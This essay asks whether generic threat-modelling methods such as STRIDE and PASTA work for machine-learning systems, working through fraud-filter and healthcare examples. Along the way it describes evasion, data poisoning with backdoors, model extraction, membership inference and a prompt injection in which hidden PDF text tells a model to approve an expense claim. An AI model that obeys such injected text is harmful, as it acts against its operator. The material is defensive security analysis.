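# Do Generic Threat Modeling Frameworks Work for Machine Learning Systems?

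## What is threat modeling, and what makes a machine learning system different?

Threat modeling is the structured analysis of what could go wrong with a system's security and how to address it. Engineers usually do it at design time, when changes are easy to make, and they work more from a diagram or description of the system than from its code. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system" to highlight security and privacy concerns. Much of the early work took place at Microsoft from about 1999, when Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the paper that introduced STRIDE, a list of six threat types that is still the best-known threat modeling aid. Other general methods include PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis), which Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana published in 2015, and Trike.

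The designers of these generic frameworks made them for conventional information systems, such as web applications and company databases. A machine learning system gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's rules, so it is not obvious that the same methods work for it. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a report for the EU-funded SPATIAL project, gives the main reason to think that they do, at least for the first steps. The frameworks describe a system by its functions, components and users, not by its technical detail.

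### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities, attacks and controls

A company might have its employees claim expenses through a website. They upload receipts, a program checks each claim against the company's rules, and the finance department pays. The database of claims is an asset, which is anything of value to the people with a stake in the system, from a server to a reputation. A threat is an event that could harm the asset, such as somebody changing the amount on a claim after a manager has approved it. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the event possible, such as a page that lets any employee open and edit any claim by typing its number into the address bar. An attack happens when someone uses that page to change an approved claim. A control is a safeguard, such as a check on the server that rejects all edits after approval and any edit by someone other than the claim's owner. This control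 prevents the attack, but Marchal and colleagues also count controls that detect an incident, limit its damage or deter the attacker.

People use the word "threat" in different ways. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues acknowledge in *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's 2006 introduction to STRIDE, that the word is open to interpretation, and Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* mentions that some security people use it for the attacker. In STRIDE, a threat is something that could happen, not a person. Risk is a separate concept that combines how bad the event would be with how likely it is.

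### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a co-author of the 2006 article, reduced threat modeling to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains what each question is for and why the exact wording matters.

The team answers "What are we working on?" by agreeing on a description of the system. For the expenses site, this would cover the employees, the website, the checking program, the database and the finance staff. Many teams draw a data flow diagram, but Shostack also accepts whiteboard sketches and state machines. He is stricter about the words "working on", because teams that ask what they are "building" tend to reopen parts that they finished long ago and can only change at great expense.

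The team answers "What can go wrong?" by listing threats, a step called threat elicitation. For example, an outsider might read the employees' bank details, or an employee might deny having filed a claim. The team can brainstorm freely or go through a mnemonic such as STRIDE.

"What are we going to do about it?" has four kinds of answer. The team can mitigate a risk with a control, eliminate it by removing the feature that causes it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. The company in the example might well eliminate one risk by deleting the identity card scans it collected at sign-up and never used.

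The question "Did we do a good job?" was originally a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that somebody had filed the bugs. It now also covers whether the exercise was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto requires only a "good enough" job, a wording meant for organisations just getting started.

The four questions do not refer to computers, and Shostack applies them even to crossing a busy street, so a change of technology is unlikely to make them obsolete. But because they are so general, they give little help. Someone who has never heard of an attack will not think of it just because a colleague asks what can go wrong.

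### Data flow diagrams and the STRIDE table

A data flow diagram has four types of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that supply or receive data. Hernan and his co-authors call them interactors and draw them as rectangles. Processes are running programs, drawn as circles. Data stores, such as files and databases, are drawn as two parallel lines. Data flows are movements of data, drawn as arrows. For threat modeling, analysts add trust boundaries, which are dotted lines that mark where data passes between parts with different privileges or levels of trust. On the expenses site, one trust boundary runs between the employee's browser and the company's server.

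Drawing the diagram is part of the analysis. Hernan and colleagues work through a system that collects sales figures from salespeople's laptops, and their first diagram shows a database whose data nobody reads. The customer had never mentioned a reader, but somebody must read the data, and who does so matters for security, so they treat the gap as an error. They also reduce everything on the laptops to external entities, because an attacker need not use the official client software. They find the trust boundary the most subjective symbol, since trust depends on what you are trusting somebody to do.

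After finishing the diagram, the analyst asks which of the six STRIDE threats could affect each element. Each threat type violates one security property, and most types apply to only some elements.

| Threat type | What happens | Property violated | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or system | Authentication | Yes | Yes | – | – |
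| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | Logs only | – |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches people who should not have it | Confidentiality | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | The system stops serving its users | Availability | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
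| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorisation | – | Yes | – | – |

The table leaves elevation of privilege blank for data stores because a data store only holds data and has no privilege level to elevate, according to Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*. The entry for logs, which the 2006 table lacks, comes from the same post and covers an attacker who may flood a log with entries in order to deny an action later. According to the post, Microsoft's teams at first had the six categories but no table, and they sat in large meetings asking what the spoofing threat to each component might be. They found this too haphazard and replaced it with STRIDE-per-element, the version with the table.

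The table makes the work systematic but long. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The 2006 table gives 166 combinations of element and threat type for this diagram, and analysts must still identify the concrete attacks.

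Dealing with all 166 does not prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that individually secure components may not be secure together, and that threats often appear only when engineers combine systems whose original assumptions no longer hold.

### PASTA, attack trees and DREAD

PASTA places this sort of analysis within a longer, seven-stage process. The team sets business and security objectives, including legal requirements, defines the technical scope, and breaks the application down into components and data flows. In the fourth stage, it analyses the threats. It then looks for vulnerabilities in the design and code and matches them to those threats, models the attacks that could exploit them, and estimates the business impact and chooses countermeasures. VerSprite, UcedaVélez's company, regards STRIDE as a complement that can help list threats in the fourth stage,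 which relies on intelligence reports and lists of known attacks. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, points out that an analyst who works only from known threats will miss those that arise from the peculiarities of a new design.

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways to achieve it on the branches below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly. Most branches are alternatives (OR nodes), but some steps must succeed together (AND nodes). For example, an eavesdropper must listen to the owner and also get the owner to say the combination. If the analyst assigns a cost to each leaf, they can calculate the cost of every node above it. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND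 node costs the sum of its children.

The tree then shows how much a countermeasure would raise the cost of an attack. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because threatening that person would then be cheaper. The tree does not supply the goal at its root, so *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), a paper that compares nine threat modeling and adversary-analysis frameworks, classes attack trees as a tool for depth rather than discovery.

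DREAD is a method for scoring threats already found. The name stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a chapter from the same Wisconsin course, describes scoring each factor from 0 to 10 and using the total, at most 50, to prioritize threats. Microsoft developed the method but has since stopped using it, largely because the scores were so subjective.

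### Training, deployment and inference

Suppose the company replaces its rule-checking program with a model that scores each claim for likely fraud. During training, an algorithm goes through past claims that auditors have labelled honest or fraudulent and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its scores mostly agree with the labels. The developers set aside some claims to test the trained model. Deployment means putting the model into the live website, and inference is each use of it there to score a new claim. Many teams retrain their models from time to time, so claims that arrive during deployment later become training data.

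Most of this system is still ordinary software. The libraries, the servers and the interface through which the website queries the model need the same protection as in any other system, and Marchal and colleagues think conventional methods can provide it. They attribute the differences to one fact, that the model's behaviour comes from its training data, and draw four consequences from it.

Information from the training data ends up inside the model and can leak through its outputs, even if the company has encrypted the original records well. Anyone who can alter the training data can alter the model. Nobody can check a model's parameters for mistakes the way a reviewer checks code, and tests give only statistical evidence about the inputs tried. This is a problem for the many teams that build on a model from an outside supplier. There is also no simple rule for telling a malicious input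 from a harmless one, because people use machine learning for tasks where they cannot write down such rules. The website can check that an upload is a picture of the right size, but it cannot check whether someone has arranged the pixels to mislead the model.

### Five kinds of attack

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems, have named the attacks that exploit these weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, sorts them partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, model extraction and membership inference target a model already in use.

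An evasion attack is an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong output. Some writers call this a perturbation attack when the attacker slightly alters an existing input. For example, researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to make an image classifier misread them. The program runs as its developers intended but gives the wrong answer. Attackers do not always need mathematics. Investigators cited by Vassilev and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

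In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes what a model learns by manipulating its training data or training process. An employee of the company above could pad dozens of small claims and let busy managers approve them. After the next retraining, the model may classify similar claims as honest. Some poisoning attacks leave the model accurate on nearly all inputs but plant a backdoor, a pattern chosen by the attacker that triggers a wrong output whenever it appears.

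Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. A rival firm with an ordinary customer account could send thousands of invented claims to a fraud-scoring service, record the scores, and train its own model on the claims and scores. The copy is worth money in itself, and an attacker can also use it to practise attacks on the original. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's e-mail filter by training a copy of it and using what they learned against the real one.

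Membership inference means using a model's outputs to find out whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If the company trained its model only on the files of employees under investigation, anyone who can establish that a colleague's claims were in the training data learns that the colleague was under investigation.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive both their instructions and their data as text. The attacker places text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. If a language model reads the uploaded receipts, an employee could add a line of white text to a PDF instructing the model to mark the claim as approved. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that prompt injection ranks first in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks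 that security practitioners maintain.

### The five parts of a framework

Whether STRIDE or PASTA works for machine learning systems is a separate question for each part of the framework, and a framework has at least five parts: a process, a diagram notation, a set of threat categories, a body of knowledge about attacks, and a way of scoring risk. Practitioners have long replaced some of these while keeping others, which suggests that some parts can work even when others don't.

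The process is the order of work, such as the four questions or PASTA's seven stages. It doesn't require a particular notation. For example, Hernan and colleagues allow a UML diagram, another standard way of drawing software, in place of the data flow diagram, as long as the analyst still breaks the system into parts and examines each one.

Threat categories and the security properties behind them are just as replaceable. LINDDUN, a method for privacy, copies the structure of STRIDE but has its own seven categories. One is non-repudiation, which STRIDE treats as a property to protect but LINDDUN treats as a threat, because a person may have good reason to want deniability. Beyer concludes that LINDDUN's analysis comes from its categories rather than its diagramming.

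Knowing the threat categories is different from knowing specific attacks, though the two are easily confused. In the 2006 sales example, the authors first apply the six threat types to the system's flows, stores and processes. They then consult a ready-made threat tree, a checklist in tree form, for tampering with a data flow. Its first question concerns replay, the sending of a valid message a second time, and they realise that a salesperson could submit the same figures twice and win a trip to Hawaii. The attack was neither new nor difficult, and the category had led them to the right place, but they found the attack only by using the checklist. Such checklists are specific to particular technologies. The authors warn that whole classes of attack apply to one technology and not to another, and that analysts simply have to know the ones that affect theirs.

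Risk scoring comes last and depends on the earlier steps, but a team can drop or replace it without changing them, as Microsoft did when it gave up DREAD and kept STRIDE. Scoring also requires someone who can estimate how reliably an attack works and how much skill it takes. That analyst needs up-to-date knowledge of the attacks, as Marchal and colleagues observe of DREAD.

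## Why would a framework made for conventional systems apply to machine learning?

A generic framework describes what each component does, not how it works inside, so it should apply whether a programmer wrote the component's rules or an algorithm learned them from data. Marchal and colleagues make this case briefly in the SPATIAL report, then spend several paragraphs on its limits. They are right about both, because the abstraction that lets the frameworks apply to machine learning also hides some threats specific to trained models.

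### The independence argument

Marchal and colleagues begin with a broad claim. Methods such as STRIDE, DREAD and Trike are generic enough for "literally any system", so they should suit machine learning systems as well. On its own this proves little, since a method can apply to everything simply because it asks for so little. The reasoning that follows is more specific. In numbered form, with premises 3 and 6 added because the text takes them for granted, it runs:

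1. The first steps of a generic framework produce a description of the system: its functions, its components, the parties who interact with it, and assumptions about how it works.
2. This description concerns functionality and is independent of technical specifications.
3. Machine learning systems have functions, components and parties, and people make assumptions about how they work.
4. Therefore, the first steps can describe a machine learning system.
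5. Machine learning systems are similar to conventional information systems.
6. In conventional systems, the first steps let analysts identify threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of assets.
7. Therefore, the first steps let analysts identify such threats to machine learning systems too.

Lines 1 to 4 are the independence argument. Lines 5 to 7 are a related claim that also depends on the premise that the two kinds of system are alike.

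The independence argument holds for most of what it covers. A fraud filter has users, inputs, outputs and a purpose whether or not anyone trained it, and an analyst can record them without knowing what a parameter is. Assumptions are the exception, because they depend on technical knowledge of how the system works. A team that knows only ordinary software may assume, without noticing, that a program's answers contain only what a programmer told it to include, which is false for a trained model. The framework still prompts the team to write down its assumptions, but it can't identify which ones are doubtful.

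The companion claim is partly true, and how far it holds depends on the asset. Marchal and colleagues distinguish two groups of assets from the ordinary software that conventional methods can protect. The first group (inputs, outputs and the model) has counterparts in ordinary software but differs from them in its characteristics. The second group (data sources, training and validation data, and pre-trained models) is specific to machine learning.

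An analyst can still state threats to all of these assets in general terms, such as someone reading the training data, altering the model or stopping it from answering. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it is enough to prompt a team to restrict access to the training database. But the same general threat can come about in different ways. Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities treats a leak through a misconfigured storage account as ordinary information disclosure and lists membership inference separately. Outsiders learn something about the training data in both cases, but a conventional analyst would expect only the storage leak.

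### Two fraud filters with the same diagram

An analyst who works only from a description of a system cannot find a threat that depends on a detail the description leaves out. Suppose two systems have the same description, but only one is open to a particular attack. The analyst will derive the same list of threats for both. That list must be wrong about one of them, because it either omits the attack for the vulnerable system or includes it for the other.

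For example, a payments company screens card payments for online shops. A shop sends the details of each payment to the company's filter, which returns a fraud score between 0 and 1. A file loaded by the filter determines how it scores payments. In the data flow diagram, the shop is an external entity, the filter is a process, the file is a data store, and a trust boundary separates the shop from the filter.

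Filter A's file contains rules that the company's fraud staff wrote by hand. One rule might raise the score if a card is new and the goods are going abroad. No rule mentions a customer. Filter B's file contains the parameters of a model trained on several years of customer records. The diagram of the deployed system is the same for both.

A dishonest shop that sends enough test payments to filter A can work out some of the rules. This leak reveals nothing about past customers, because the file contains no information about them. Filter B can leak its training records through its answers. STRIDE's table lists information disclosure as a threat to every process, so both filters get the same entry, which does not specify what could leak or how.

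The leak arises because training reduces the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct label. For a yes-or-no label, a common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training reduces the loss on the training records in particular, so they tend to have a lower loss than records outside the training data. Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describe a simple attack based on this difference in their taxonomy for NIST. The attacker computes the loss for a record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training records.

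Suppose the threshold is 0.10, and the shop has the details of a payment it knows is fraudulent. If filter B returns a score of 0.97, the loss is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, and the shop guesses the payment was in the training data. If the score is 0.70, the loss is about 0.36, and the shop guesses it was not. Either guess may be wrong, because some payments are easy to classify even for a model that was not trained on them.

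More careful attackers correct for this. In an attack called LiRA, they train imitation models, some with the target record and some without, and fit a normal distribution to the outputs of each group. They then compare how probable the real model's output is under each distribution. Other attacks work even if the filter returns only "accept" or "refuse". An attacker who has part of a customer's record can also try different values for a missing field and look for the one that gets the response typical of a training record.

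The shop uses the query interface as any customer would, without breaking into anything. Marchal and colleagues think conventional methods can protect this interface, among other assets. But passwords and encryption, which keep strangers out, do not stop a paying customer from sending well-chosen queries.

Experiments on real payment data confirm that a fraud model behaves differently on its training records. *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) trained a classifier on a public set of card transactions and tried to tell batches of the classifier's training records from batches of other records. The method recognised 37 of 40 training batches and wrongly flagged 7 of the 40 others. This doesn't establish that a shop could pick out one customer, because the experiment classified whole batches and used only 984 transactions, half of them fraudulent.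 One of the measurements also required training the model further on each batch, which a shop with only query access could not do.

*TabPATE* (2026) tested a situation closer to the shop's. Its model receives private records as worked examples when it makes a prediction, instead of learning from them beforehand. The tests checked whether an attacker could tell from the predictions if a given record was among the examples. The predictions leaked this information in all four settings, including one where the attacker could only send queries and receive labels. Attackers who could obtain probabilities or insert their own examples did better.

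### Adding the training pipeline to the diagram

A team can make the two filters look different by including the steps that produced the file. In the diagram for filter A, a member of the fraud staff writes the rules. In the diagram for filter B, a store of customer records feeds a training process, which writes the model file. The analyst can then ask who can read or change the records. The team can choose the symbol for the model itself separately, and any choice would distinguish the two systems.

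Microsoft made this extension early. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the company's existing threat modeling practice and brings training data stores, and the machines that host them, into its scope. It presents this as a change in how to view trust boundaries. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog describes that heading as puzzling, because tracking where training data comes from seemed to mean tracking more boundaries, not viewing them differently. The point is fair and favours the independence argument, since the old notation can represent the additional boundaries without any change.

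But the larger diagram still doesn't show that anyone can recover the records, because an arrow doesn't show how much of each record is passed on. Suppose the company also runs a program that adds up the month's fraud losses and stores the total, which shops can look up. As in filter B, customer records flow into a process, the process writes a file, and another process uses the file to answer queries. Yet a single total over a million payments discloses almost nothing about any one customer.

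A trained model may retain far more. One common type, the random forest, combines many decision trees. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) reports that an attack called DRAFT uses the structure of a random forest to reconstruct most of its training data. The attacker needs the model itself, not just its answers. If shops could run filter B on their own computers, the shops might be able to reconstruct much of the company's customer data.

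Two trained filters with identical pipelines can differ in how much they leak. Marchal and colleagues note that membership inference works better against a model that is overfitted, meaning that it fits its training records too closely, and against one trained on less diverse data. The company could also train with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. None of these differences changes the boxes and arrows in the system's diagram. *TabPATE* tests an even clearer case, in which the private records flow into the model at the moment of use. The diagram of the deployed system already includes those records, yet an analyst could still assume that the predictions are harmless.

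Someone therefore has to add the knowledge separately. Marshall and colleagues do this with questions for a security review. They ask where the training data comes from and, for each way of querying the model, whether an attacker could use it to extract training data. The second question is needed because the diagram doesn't make the answer obvious.

Others build the knowledge into the description. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) draw dependencies between assets, such as the one from a training dataset to a model. They also divide confidentiality into four things an attacker might be able to do, including "indirectly inspect" an asset by inferring its properties from how it is used. An analyst who checks all four for filter B's customer records will arrive at the right question. But the description then depends on technical detail, because adding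 the dependency required knowing how models learn.

### Conventional diagrams hide flaws too

A defender of generic frameworks can reply that ordinary software has the same problem. Heartbleed, which Marchal and colleagues name as an example of a known vulnerability, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back the message plus adjacent contents of the server's memory, which might include passwords or keys. Servers with and without the check have the same data flow diagram, but only those without it leak secrets this way. Nobody concludes that STRIDE is unsuitable for web servers. Analysts always bring knowledge that the diagram lacks, and Marchal and colleagues accept that virtually all threat models require technical expertise.

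The reply is correct, but the comparison with memory bugs makes missing Filter B's leak look less serious than it is. Heartbleed was a coding mistake, and companies have other ways to find those, such as code review and automated testing. Filter B can leak without any coding mistake, because somebody decided to train a model on customer records and let outsiders query it. That is a design decision, and Marchal and colleagues value threat modeling because it can find design flaws that testing and code review would miss. If the threat model misses this one, the later checks probably will too.

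It may also be impossible to fix a flaw in a model without making the model less accurate. OpenSSL's maintainers could add the missing check without making the library work any worse. But NIST's taxonomy cites research on constructed learning tasks in which a model has to memorise training data to be accurate.

A statistical database is a closer parallel. It releases totals and averages but never an individual record. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can reconstruct individual data from enough of these answers. The US Census Bureau later studied this risk on a large scale in its own data, and the results led it to use differential privacy in the 2020 census. During such an attack, the software works as designed, and the system's diagram contains only a database, a query process and a user. Threats of this kind therefore predate concerns about trained models, and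 a team that knows about reconstruction attacks can include them in an ordinary threat model.

The two filters count against any threat model that relies on the diagram alone, whether or not the system uses machine learning. The difference is how much knowledge analysts can add to the diagram, and Marchal and colleagues think few security experts know enough about machine learning.

### Which steps the argument supports

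A finished threat model typically has seven parts, according to Marchal and colleagues. For filter B, the argument supports them to different degrees.

| Part of the threat model | Example for filter B | Does the argument support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and components | The filter scores payments using a file of parameters | Yes |
| Interactions and parties | Shops send payments, and past customers' records train the model | Yes, if the team includes training in its scope |
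| Assumptions | Scores reveal nothing about past customers | It supports listing them but not judging them |
| Threats | An outsider learns about a customer from the training data | In general terms |
| Vulnerabilities | The model has a lower loss on its training records than on other payments | No |
| Controls | Training with differential privacy | No |
| Validation | The company tries membership inference on its own model | No |

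In PASTA, a team can complete the first three stages as it would for any application and can begin the fourth, threat analysis, with general threats to each asset. After that, the team needs to know how models fail in order to identify the attacks that could carry out those threats, find the vulnerabilities behind them and choose countermeasures. Marchal and colleagues similarly consider existing methods suited to the initial steps and see the difficulties begin when analysts look for vulnerabilities.

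A general threat such as "an outsider learns about a customer from the training data" is still worth listing, because the team can then ask a specialist whether it is possible. But the team may rely on a conventional control instead of asking. It might encrypt the customer database, restrict access to it and mark the threat as dealt with, even though an outsider could still learn about customers from the filter's answers to queries.

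### The objection from Breier and colleagues

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, take the opposing view that existing risk frameworks do not extend naturally to the vulnerabilities that machine learning introduces. They focus mainly on general security standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, but also ask how threat modeling frameworks could cover problems unique to machine learning.

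They give several reasons. Developers build a model from data rather than a specification, and the development cycle differs substantially from that of traditional software. Machine learning systems are non-deterministic. Their inputs are so large, and the relationship between input and output so complex, that exhaustive testing is difficult or impossible. As a result, new classes of attack keep emerging, and the designers of the general frameworks could not account for attacks that had not yet appeared. Breier and colleagues add that a model is never certain to be right, so an attacker might lower the model's success rate without anyone noticing.

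Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Exhaustive testing is rarely possible for conventional software either, since a function that takes two 64-bit numbers already has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs. Non-determinism does not explain the leak in filter B, which could disclose its training records even if it always gave the same payment the same score. The missing specification matters much more. If a rule in filter A misfires, a tester can compare the result with what the fraud staff intended. No document lays down the right score for each payment in filter B, and the model's behaviour comes only from the customer data. The diagram of the deployed system leaves out this dependence on customer data, so the objection and the two-filter example concern the same omission.

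Yet Breier and colleagues acknowledge that their framework keeps much of the traditional structure. An organisation identifies its assets and the tasks that depend on models, estimates how important each one is, and rates the protective measures it has in place. This produces scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The new material is mostly in the measures, some of which are specific to data and models, such as the quality of labelling. A supporter of the independence argument could accept nearly all of this framework.

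In an appendix to *AI RMF 1.0*, its general 2023 framework for managing AI risks, NIST considers existing approaches to cybersecurity risk applicable to AI systems. But it also finds existing frameworks unable to deal comprehensively with evasion, model extraction and membership inference.

NIST has since begun to adapt SP 800-53, one of the standards that Breier and colleagues had in mind. A draft outline from NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. It was still the latest draft in October 2026, according to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The outline works through 11 controls as examples, including one on threat modeling, and keeps the original requirements for all of them. NIST adds a recommendation on when to scan for vulnerabilities, but otherwise adds only discussion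 of how the controls apply to AI.

One of the 11 is a control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a system. The NIST draft keeps its heading and requirement but adds an explanation that training data can leak through ordinary use of the application, as happens with filter B. The old control was broad enough to include this leak, but someone who knew about the leak had to add it to the text. The 11 controls are only a sample, and NIST has asked reviewers to identify gaps that might require entirely new ones.

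## How should a trained model be drawn in a data flow diagram?

Analysts can draw a trained model in an ordinary data flow diagram, but they have to decide whether to draw it as an external entity, a data store or a process. In *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to language models, Shostack (2026) considers the existing notation sufficient for such systems. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a threat modeling method for applications built on language models, also keeps the four standard element types.

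A trained model can fit the usual definitions of a data store, a process and an external entity, so those definitions don't settle how to draw it. Its parameters are stored in a file, a server loads the file and runs the model, and the server may belong to another company. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), any code outside the team's control can be an external entity.

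### What analysts ask about each symbol

The choice matters because STRIDE's table assigns different threats to different element types. For the payments company's filter B, the fraud model trained on customer records, the table gives these results:

| Threat type | Example for filter B | External entity | Data store | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake server returns scores in the filter's place | Yes | – | Yes |
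| Tampering | Someone replaces the parameters | – | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Someone who changed the filter's settings denies it | Yes | Logs only | Yes |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains the parameters | – | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | A flood of queries stops the scoring | – | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker uses the filter's server to gain further rights | – | – | Yes |

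An analyst who draws the filter as an entity considers two threat types for it, compared with six for a process. The analyst still considers tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for each of the flows of queries and scores, and so can ask what shops might learn from the scores. But nothing prompts the analyst to ask who can change the parameters, which is a serious omission if the company keeps them on its own server.

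Microsoft explained in its 2007 post that it lists few threats for entities because an entity could be anything, including a human being, so most of the threats don't make sense. That reason doesn't apply to a model that a company runs itself.

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) reviewed how earlier studies had drawn the model and found no common approach. *Threat Modeling for Mobile Health Systems* (Cagnazzo, Hertlein and colleagues, 2018) drew it as a single external entity. The model was marginal to that paper, which focused on authentication and encryption for small devices, but the diagram gave analysts no reason to ask about tampering with the model. In a 2022 study of a network intrusion detection system, Alatwi and Morisset drew data preparation and training as processes but the deployed model as an entity. This is harder to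 justify, since their diagram shows the organisation doing its own training.

In *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation*, Wilhjelm and Younis (2020) drew a third-party model as a process, so all six threat types apply to it. Jaal and Bahsi object that this single process combines the application software with the repository that holds the model. An attacker might steal the model file from the repository without touching the application, and a diagram with one circle for both doesn't show this.

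### A healthcare system with its own model

Jaal and Bahsi then drew a healthcare system whose owner develops and runs the model in-house. Sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a controller sends the readings through a phone app to a central healthcare system, where patients and doctors look up medical records. The central system also requests predictions from the model. Doctors use these in their decisions, and patients receive them as recommendations. The diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores, 25 data flows and six security boundaries, their term for trust boundaries.

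The machine learning part of the diagram consists of four processes, one data store and nine flows. A data engineering process cleans and labels the records, a training process produces a model, and a tuning process optimises it and sends it to the model registry. The registry is the data store that holds the models with their version numbers and settings, and the central system sends its queries there. A monitoring process regularly checks whether the predictions are still accurate. One boundary surrounds data engineering, another surrounds training and tuning, and a third surrounds the registry and monitoring.

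Jaal and Bahsi use a version of the STRIDE table that lists repudiation for every data store. For the machine learning part, it gives 55 combinations of threat type and element: 24 for the processes, 4 for the registry and 27 for the flows. They leave out the three flows that stay within a boundary, which reduces the total to 46.

They identified 18 threats: eight adversarial, such as copying the model by querying it, and ten conventional, such as stealing the model file through a flaw in a network service. The master's thesis behind the paper, *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024), lists all 18. Only 11 are different threats, because some appear at more than one element. Data poisoning, for example, appears once for the flow of training data and once for the data engineering process.

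Ten of the 18 threats concern data flows, the arrows in the diagram, including all the attacks that work through queries. Jaal and Bahsi list evasion as a form of tampering under the query flow, and membership inference under the prediction flow. They would probably have found both attacks even if they had drawn the registry as an entity.

But attaching these attacks to an arrow may have encouraged them to imagine an attacker who intercepts the traffic. In their example of evasion, someone alters the patient data on its way to the model. For membership inference, they suggest the attacker might pose as one of the system's processes. Jaal's thesis states that attacks on the model require a conventional attack beforehand, while the later paper says this is true "in various situations". Marshall and colleagues observed in 2019 that many attacks begin with legitimate access to the interface for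 querying a model. In the healthcare system, a patient with an ordinary account may be able to submit misleading readings or study the recommendations without intercepting any traffic.

### What four experts found missing

To check the results, Jaal sent a questionnaire to four experts with backgrounds in security, machine learning or both. All four accepted the registry as a data store and considered every listed threat relevant. One suggested splitting the registry into one element for the deployed model and another for older versions and metadata. Three wanted performance monitoring to start earlier, during tuning, so that the team could improve a weak model before deploying it.

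The experts also named privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees, physical attacks and backdoors as missing threats. Jaal had excluded these because they were not specific to machine learning. That is a weak reason for excluding backdoors, since an attacker can plant one in a model by poisoning its training data, an attack the thesis mentions. The 2025 paper concedes that backdoor attacks can target the development stage and that privilege escalation and insider threats should be reconsidered.

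The thesis nevertheless concludes that its authors found all the relevant threats specific to machine learning. A survey of four experts from their professional networks can't establish that, especially since the experts named additional threats. The survey does suggest that the diagram is understandable and the listed threats are reasonable.

### A registry that makes predictions

Jaal and Bahsi drew the model registry as a data store because, like a database, it usually answers queries and doesn't start connections itself. They decided against drawing it as an entity because they could then have considered only spoofing and repudiation threats. The thesis admits that the registry is not a classical data store, since it holds a model that makes predictions.

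A running model should be drawn as a process rather than a data store, because it computes a prediction for each new patient instead of looking up a stored record. Unlike stored data, it also runs under an account whose rights an attacker could exploit.

The diagram therefore gives analysts no reason to ask about two threats to the running model:

- **Spoofing:** An attacker could set up a false registry and return invented diagnoses. The analyst might still notice this when considering tampering with the predictions, but the controls differ. Protecting messages from alteration doesn't help if the central system connects to the wrong server.
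- **Elevation of privilege:** An attacker who takes control of the program that runs the model can do whatever its account permits, such as reading other patients' records. No arrow in the diagram brings this threat back.

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025), the same co-author helped to draw a language model as a process. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered a data store but chose a process so that they could include spoofing and elevation of privilege. They describe an attacker who poses as the component that sends the model its prompts, and a model that gains excessive rights because its access controls are badly configured.

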